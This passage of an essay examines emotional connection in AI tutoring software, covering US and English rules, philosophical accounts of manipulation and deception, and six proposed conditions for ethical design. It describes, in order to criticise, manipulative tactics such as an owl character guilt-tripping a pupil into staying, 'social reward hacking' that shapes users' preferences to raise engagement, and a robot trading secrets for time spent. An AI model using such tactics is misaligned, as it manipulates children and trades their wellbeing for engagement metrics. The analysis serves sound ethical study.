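### American laws and school bans

Some American states regulate companion chatbots, and their laws can apply to a tutor that is sociable enough. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers AI systems that give humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer-service bots and some game characters and voice assistants, but has no general exemption for tutors. A homework tutor that remembers a pupil and chats about friendships might therefore be covered, even if its maker never markets it as a companion.

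New York's law, in force since November 2025, defines a companion more narrowly, as a system that remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and carries on a conversation about the user's personal life. A tutor that followed England's standards would avoid the last two, so it should fall outside the law.

Both states require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. They also require reminders that the chatbot is not human, which in California must appear at least every three hours for users the company knows are minors. A pupil who does 40 minutes of homework would finish before the first reminder was due. Neither law prevents a chatbot from having a name, calling itself "I" or acting like a friend.

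In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted access to generative AI instead. New York City announced a ban for pupils in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026). These restrictions do not distinguish between a chatbot that claims to miss its users and one that only explains fractions. They also cannot stop pupils from using either kind at home.

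### How older tutors would fare

England's standards apply to generative AI, so they do not cover older tutors with prewritten messages. But a company could easily rebuild one of those tutors with a language model. The table shows how the original designs would probably fare under the EU ban and England's rules on emotional behaviour.

| Tutor | England's rules on emotional behaviour | EU ban, if a school used it |
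|---|---|---|
| Affective AutoTutor | Fails because its character displays emotions | Banned because it reads faces and posture |
| Jane and Jake (Wayang Outpost) | Fails because the characters claim to feel frustrated | Banned because sensors detect frustration |
| Scooter | Fails because a cartoon dog shows anger | Allowed because it detects guessing, not emotion |
| Herman the Bug | Fails because he has a name and a personality | Allowed because he detects no emotions |
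| GazeTutor | Probably fails because it has an animated character | Probably banned because it infers attention from eye movements |
| UNC-ITSPOKE | Mostly passes because it adds explanations, not sympathy | Unclear because uncertainty in a voice may not count as an emotion |
| Betty's Brain | Unclear because teaching Betty might count as roleplay | Allowed because it detects no emotions |

Complying with the rules would remove little of proven value from most of these tutors. Scooter could assign its extra exercises without the dog, and UNC-ITSPOKE could offer its explanations to every student who asked. The loss would be greater with Betty, because students worked harder when they believed they were teaching someone. The exception for roleplay could cover Betty, but a class might teach the same character for weeks, which may be too long to count as a time-limited scene.

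A plain algebra tutor would comply with every rule on friendliness but could still fall short in detecting distress. If it accepts only equations, a pupil cannot tell it about a bad day, and the software could look only for indirect clues, such as use at three in the morning.

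## When a tutor may use emotional connection as a means

Good teachers use their pupils' trust to get them to work. A mathematics teacher who spends ten minutes talking to a sullen pupil about football probably hopes, among other things, that the pupil will try the fractions afterwards. If that were wrong, a lot of good teaching would be wrong. Anyone who objects to a tutoring program doing something similar therefore needs a reason beyond its use of feelings as a means.

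A system uses emotional connection as a means when it builds or draws on someone's feelings towards it to bring about a further result. A tutor does this if it words a correction gently because pupils who see that wording attempt more problems, but not if it does so just to be civil. Such use may be quite harmless, but it is hard to say when it goes too far.

### What a caring teacher does with trust

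The philosopher Nel Noddings described how teachers build and use trust as part of care ethics, an approach to morality that starts from relationships instead of separate individuals. In *The caring relation in teaching* (Noddings, 2012), a caring teacher first tries to understand what a pupil is going through, then directs their energy towards the pupil's needs and responds. Finally, the pupil shows that they have received the care, perhaps by nodding or going back to work with more energy. Noddings holds that without this last step there is no caring relation, however hard the teacher has tried.

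Her main example is a pupil who hates school, especially mathematics. The teacher puts the curriculum aside for a while and talks with the pupil about other things. Once they trust each other, the teacher may get the pupil to cooperate with the mathematics, or the two may agree that the pupil can reasonably take another path. The second possibility separates the teacher from a skilled salesperson, because what the teacher learns about the pupil can change the goal. A tutoring program that has to finish the unit on fractions can use what it learns only to find a better way to finish it.

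In an earlier essay, *Caring in education*, Noddings argues that pupils who trust a teacher are more likely to accept what the teacher tries to teach, and less likely to see it as interference. She also warns that care can turn into coercion. Some teachers work hard for goals they have chosen for their pupils and expect thanks "some day", while the pupils complain that nobody cares.

Software fits this account badly. Noddings wants teachers to attend receptively to pupils rather than diagnose them against a fixed standard, and an emotion detector can only diagnose. She also criticises researchers who score teachers' behaviour without asking whether pupils feel cared for. With software, it is easier to make the opposite mistake of relying only on whether pupils feel cared for. Pupils gave Grimace, the simple algebra character, nearly top marks for caring, but that was no evidence that anyone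 had paid attention to them.

Under the standard Noddings offers in her essays, a teacher may draw on a pupil's trust while remaining open to what the pupil wants. She argues from cases and experience, so the essays don't prove that trust improves test results.

### One message and several accounts of manipulation

Suppose a pupil has done 40 minutes of algebra and starts to close the program. A cartoon owl droops, and a message appears: "I'll be so sad if you stop now. One more, for me?" Many people would call this manipulative. Philosophers disagree about why, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) surveys the main accounts.

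**Bypassing reason.** On a strict reading, manipulation changes a person's behaviour by bypassing their deliberation entirely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does. The owl's plea doesn't qualify, since the pupil reads it and decides what to do. On a looser reading, any non-rational influence on a decision is manipulation. That includes the owl's plea, but also graphic smoking warnings and dressing up for a job interview, which few people consider manipulative.

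**Hidden influence.** Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Users can see the owl's plea but may not know the company's reason for it. The company might, for example, have kept the wording because it lengthened sessions. Radim Belohrad's version focuses on concealed intentions, so under it an owl whose sadness served a hidden usage target would count as manipulative. Neither version easily explains why nagging and guilt trips still seem manipulative when everyone can see what is going on.

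On the **trickery** view, a manipulator induces a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. The pupil may believe that the owl will be sad, or feel guilty about stopping after a respectable 40 minutes. This view explains well what is wrong with the plea, but it works less well for open pressure, where the target need not be mistaken about anything.

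Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because the doctor has made clear that refusal would be upsetting. The patient could refuse, but it would be awkward. The owl applies the same kind of pressure by making it awkward to leave.

**Exploiting weakness.** Joel Rudinow counts pressure as manipulation only if the manipulator aims it at a supposed weakness that makes the target unable to resist. Reluctance to disappoint a friend is usually a good quality, but it becomes such a weakness if a designer chooses the owl's words because children find them hard to refuse.

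These accounts mostly assume a person with intentions, but perhaps nobody chose the owl's words. A company might have let software try thousands of closing messages and keep whichever made pupils stay longest. Michael Klenk, who rejects the trickery account in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, proposes that manipulators are careless, in that they influence people without caring whether their method reveals any reason to act. That describes the company fairly well, whether or not we also say the software manipulates.

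Few philosophers think manipulation is always wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that later opens up new careers. On one common view, manipulation always counts against an action, but other considerations can outweigh it. Even then, getting the same result without manipulation would be better, and tutoring software can nearly always do that. The owl's designers could replace the plea with "One more like this would show whether you've got it. It will still be here tomorrow."

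### Does sympathy from software deceive?

A different objection, that emotional connection deceives the child, applies even to a kind message at the right moment. Sharkey and Sharkey (2020) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that a robot deceives a child who comes to believe that it cares, even if its makers only meant to entertain. In support, they quote the psychologist Sherry Turkle, who wrote in 2017 that companion machines offer children "the illusion of companionship without the demands of friendship". They argue that deception needs no intention, as when birds leave the edible viceroy butterfly alone because it looks like the inedible monarch, or when some people with dementia take a toy doll for a real baby.

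Amanda and Noel Sharkey judge such deception by its likely effects, whatever the makers intended, and don't condemn all of it. A child might confide in a robot without knowing who else will receive the information, or come to prefer a companion that always agrees over friends who sometimes disagree. They accept that the evidence about children is thin, partly because it would be unethical to deprive children of human company for an experiment. They had already raised the issue of deceiving children in *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010).

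Tom Sorell and Heather Draper set a much higher bar for wrongful deception. They see deception only where a design misleads people into taking a robot for a real person or animal, and consider it wrong only where it serves the deceiver's interests. *Child-Robot Interaction*, in American Scientist, notes that no one has shown that these problems are unique to robots, or that robots isolate children more than television does. The comparison with television is fair for isolation, but unlike a television, a robot can react when a child gets up to leave.

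In *Robot Betrayal*, John Danaher distinguishes three ways a robot might deceive people. It can mislead them about the outside world, appear to have an inner state that it lacks, or conceal a capacity that it has. Danaher argues that the mere appearance of an inner state is not really deception, and that concealing a capacity is the serious case because it amounts to betrayal. A tutor could do all three by marking a wrong answer as right, displaying "I'm sad", and recording a pupil's confessions without making that clear.

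The third of these usually gets too little attention. Even a tutor with no face, name or claim to feelings could betray the trust of a pupil who did not know that the school received reports.

Danaher's leniency about apparent feelings is harder to accept when a company uses them to keep a pupil from leaving, as it does with the owl's sadness. But the deception objection doesn't fully explain the harm. People can feel guilty about leaving a character they know is not real, as some teenage Reddit users did, so a label reading "This owl has no feelings" would correct the false belief but might not remove the pressure to stay.

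The Sharkeys write that robots are not sentient and will not be for the foreseeable future, but Anthropic says it is uncertain whether its model Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, explore the harms of presenting an AI system as close to a person. A tutor's designer does not need to settle the dispute about consciousness, because either way nobody has grounds for telling a pupil that the software will be sad if they stop doing algebra.

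### How a relationship changes what a pupil wants

AI alignment researchers usually try to make a system do what people want. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that when people feel they have a relationship with the system, researchers can't assume, as they often do, that those wants existed before people used it. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean fitting an AI to human goals while accounting for how the AI and its user influence each other.

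The influence changes both what the user wants and how the user judges whether the system has provided it. A pupil might start out wanting to pass algebra, come to enjoy the tutor's company, and then rate the tutor highly for being good company. If the developer trains the next version on those ratings, that version will be even better company, even if no one intends it.

Kirk and colleagues call the result "social reward hacking". The term extends the older AI safety idea of reward hacking, in which, for example, a robot rewarded for cleaning up mess learns to knock over vases so that it has more to clean. A system that does this socially uses emotional cues to shape people's preferences and perceptions to get short-term rewards, such as longer conversations or better ratings, while harming their long-term well-being. Flattery can work this way, as can emotional tactics that stop people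 from leaving.

In an invented experiment, a company shows the owl's plea to 1,000 pupils who are about to log off and a plain goodbye to another 1,000. Sessions average 34 minutes with the plea and 30 without it. A week later, both groups score 61 percent on a test taken without the tutor. The plea took up about 67 hours of the pupils' time (1,000 × 4 minutes) with no measurable gain in learning, yet anyone who judges the tutor by time spent will conclude that the plea improved it by 13 percent.

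The paper also sets out three conflicts within a single user, based on psychological needs for competence, autonomy and human connection. The conflict over competence is the most familiar in tutoring, because a pupil may want the answer now and the skill later. One solution is to make AI help slightly harder to get, as tutors do when they give hints first, so that people keep their abilities. The conflict over autonomy is less obvious, and arises because people take advice more readily from those they feel close to. A well-liked mathematics tutor might also influence which subjects a pupil drops.

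The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often any of this happens. Hannah Rose Kirk's later month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots tested part of the theory, and its modest effects suggest that five or ten minutes a day with a chatbot does not transform most adults' preferences. Even so, a developer cannot use pupils' ratings to justify a tactic designed to win their approval.

### What AI companies promise

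In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), a new version of its guiding principles for Claude, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*. The company wants people to return to Claude only as they return to a trusted friend, because the friend does them good and not because they feel compelled. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they want to get better at programming.

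Most tutoring falls into the second group, though a pupil with homework due may not see it that way. Under the constitution, Claude should consider what it can reasonably infer about a person's interests, which leaves a lot to its judgement. The rules on influence are firmer. Claude may appeal to emotions only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it should not tell even white lies. The owl's plea would fail on both counts. A company may still give Claude a named persona, although England's standards for school products discourage this.

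In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls its equivalent, the Model Spec, a formal framework for how its models behave. *OpenAI outlines how it wants ChatGPT to talk to teens*, from techyes, reports that the company has added principles for teenagers that include encouraging offline relationships. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model in October 2025 to respond better to "emotional reliance". The term means signs of an unhealthy attachment that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. In OpenAI's own evaluations, the change cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent.

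That definition is meant for people in trouble, so it would not cover a pupil who does ten more minutes of algebra because an owl looked sad. That harm is much smaller but could affect far more pupils. OpenAI takes a broader view in its post *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*. It expects people to form real emotional connections with ChatGPT and promises to evaluate the model's emotional impact further.

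These documents describe intentions, and Anthropic warns in its constitution that Claude's behaviour may not always match them. Lawfare describes the constitution as a company's attempt to govern its technology from within. A school that wants to rely on such a promise would do better to put it in the contract.

### Six conditions

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation, but a designer need not wait for one. Anne Barnhill suggests that in applied ethics it is often more useful to pick out the feature of an influence that worries people and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem. The arguments above point to six conditions for using emotional connection in teaching:

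1. The goal is the learner's own, or a parent or school has set it on good grounds.
2. The tactic would still be acceptable to the learner, and still work, if the learner knew about it.
3. It works by helping the learner understand the material or put effort into it.
4. The developer judges it by what learners can later do without the tutor, and not by how much they use it.
5. The learner can leave easily.
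6. The tutor makes no false or unfounded claims about its own feelings.

None of these conditions is enough alone. Disclosure rules out insincere praise, which stops working once pupils learn that everyone receives it. But some guilt trips still work after disclosure, since a person can know what a nagging relative is doing and give in anyway. The owl's plea might also meet the third and fourth conditions, because a pupil who stays will do more algebra and may learn some. If so, the case against it depends on the last two conditions.

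The easy-exit condition needs careful wording because schools don't let pupils walk out of lessons. A teacher can openly require 30 minutes of practice and deal with a pupil who refuses. Under the condition, a tutor may not use a pupil's affection to enforce or extend that requirement.

The condition on feelings allows fiction. An actor who weeps on stage isn't lying, and Askell and Carlsmith likewise distinguish sincere statements from performances that both sides understand. The exception depends on the audience, since a three-year-old may not know, as a 14-year-old does, that a character in a French café scene isn't really hungry.

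### Five test cases

Each of the following tactics has an acceptable form and an unacceptable one, so banning any of them outright would be too crude.

| Tactic | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy after failure | "Many people mix up these two steps. Want to try the first one again?" | "I feel terrible for you." |
| A disappointed character | A frown that marks a wrong answer | "You've let me down." |
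| A software pupil who needs help | "Betty got question 3 wrong. Can you find the faulty arrow?" | "Betty will be lonely if you don't come back." |
| Remembered personal details | A ratio problem about the pupil's football team | "I've been thinking about your gran." |
| A request at log-off | "Two problems left. They'll be here tomorrow." | "Please don't go yet." |

The sympathetic message has to be true of both the work and the tutor. AutoTutor often blamed the material, which was not always accurate. Askell and Carlsmith write that if someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Claude should not claim that nothing could have been done, but it can point out that hindsight makes things look clearer than they were. A tutor can likewise choose which true things to emphasise. Noddings observes that "I know how you feel" is a poor choice even between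 people, because we say it too quickly and are often wrong.

A tutor character that acts disappointed has little effect if pupils don't take the disappointment seriously. If they do, the tutor is getting its results from a feeling that nobody has reason to think it has. *Should we welcome robot teachers?* (Sharkey, 2016) describes Saya, a remote-controlled humanoid teacher that could tell a Japanese class to be quiet while looking angry. The pupils still reported that they had enjoyed the lesson, and may have treated the anger as part of a performance. A frown that only marks an answer as wrong avoids both problems, but a red cross would do the same job.

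The case for a software pupil is stronger, because its need for help is part of the exercise. Sharkey describes an experiment by Fumihide Tanaka and Shizuko Matsuzoe with 17 Japanese children aged 3 to 6. Each child learned two English verbs from the experimenter and two by teaching them to a small robot that made mistakes. The children better remembered the verbs they had taught. In another study, children taught a robot to write letters. Its programmers had designed it to make errors typical of children and to improve gradually.

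The tactic would probably still work if children knew about it. Researchers could easily check by telling half of a class of seven-year-olds, "The robot makes mistakes so that you can practise." The danger is that children could bond with the robot and, after the lesson, feel obliged to keep it company when they had wanted only help with a verb. Tanaka's group also placed a robot that giggled when patted on the head among toddlers for five months and reported long-term bonding.

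Remembering that a pupil likes football can improve the lesson, and Noddings recommends that teachers build on pupils' interests. A tutor can also use memory mainly to bring pupils back. The classroom robot Robovie, which Sharkey also describes, recognised Japanese schoolchildren by their name tags. In one trial, calling the children by name encouraged them to interact with it. In a later trial, the robot promised to tell them secrets, such as its favourite baseball team, if they spent time with it, and revealed more to those who stayed longer. The secrets were harmless, but the children earned them by spending time with the robot, whether or not they learned any English. Pupils should also be able to see and delete what a tutor remembers, because a database keeps details that a teacher would eventually forget.

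When a pupil is about to log off, a tutor's plea to stay has no advantage over a plain statement. If the pupil will lose unsaved work, the tutor should say so, and if one more problem would be useful, it can explain why.

### Can children agree to this?

A child cannot consent to an emotional tactic in the way an adult can, and parents' consent only partly makes up for this. Parents can agree to a goal and to the use of data, but that does not make it fair to frighten or shame the child in pursuit of the goal. The expectation that the pupil will approve later is a weak justification because it could excuse almost anything. Noddings criticises teachers who reason this way when they tell pupils that they will be thankful one day. The justification is even weaker if the relationship with the tutor has shaped the pupil's later opinion, as Kirk and colleagues argue it can.

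"Good grounds" should therefore mean grounds that someone can check now. A school should be able to name the skill, show that the practice improves it, and explain to pupils, in words they understand, what the tutor does and why. Pupils also need a way to refuse without filling in a form or giving a reason, such as the off switch for Wayang Outpost's characters.

A tutor can be accused of paternalism even when its goals are well founded. The philosopher Massimo Renzo argues that someone who manipulates you towards your own goal still imposes an end on you, namely that you reach it. On this view, a good purpose does not excuse making a pupil feel guilty about homework. But paternalism can also be open. A tutor that withholds the final answer and explains why is still overruling the pupil, but the pupil can see that, argue with it and complain to a teacher.

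Adults can agree to more emotional pressure. Someone learning Spanish for pleasure might ask an app to nag them every evening, in a disappointed voice if that helps. The learner has chosen the goal and the method, knows that the voice is an act, and can cancel at any time. The same reminders sent to a ten-year-old who never asked for them would fail several of the conditions.

### Who pays for restraint?

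A company that earns money from each active pupil loses money when pupils can leave easily. Sharkey and Sharkey report Matthias Scheutz's warning that firms could exploit people's bonds with robots to sell them things. De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative goodbyes from an app made adults more inclined to stop using it. This gives companies some reason for restraint, but a pupil may be unable to quit a tutor that their school has chosen.

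Schools can weaken the incentive by paying a fixed fee and asking suppliers for the results of tests pupils take without the tutor, along with any experiments on messages that affect how long pupils stay. Paying by test scores instead would let a company profit from any pressure that produced more practice, which is another reason to protect pupils' right to leave separately from the measure of success.

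The remaining worry is that these precautions will make tutors cold. Shlomo Cohen argues that people constantly use non-rational influence to put each other at ease, and that social life would go badly without it. A rule against every appeal to feeling would indeed forbid much ordinary decency, but the six conditions allow greetings, tact, encouragement and jokes. They also allow kindness that has no effect on test scores, because making an hour of algebra feel less humiliating is worthwhile in itself. A developer who offers kindness for that reason should check that it does make the hour better and that pupils do not come to depend on it.

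How much a pupil loses when a tutor is cautious about emotional connection also depends on what other help the pupil has. Sharkey sees good reasons not to welcome robots as full teachers and gives robot companions a cautious welcome at best, but discusses limited uses that offer children an education they could not otherwise get. A pupil with an attentive teacher and a parent who can explain fractions loses little if the software is somewhat impersonal. A pupil with neither loses more, but is also the most likely to keep using the software when its owl character looks sad.
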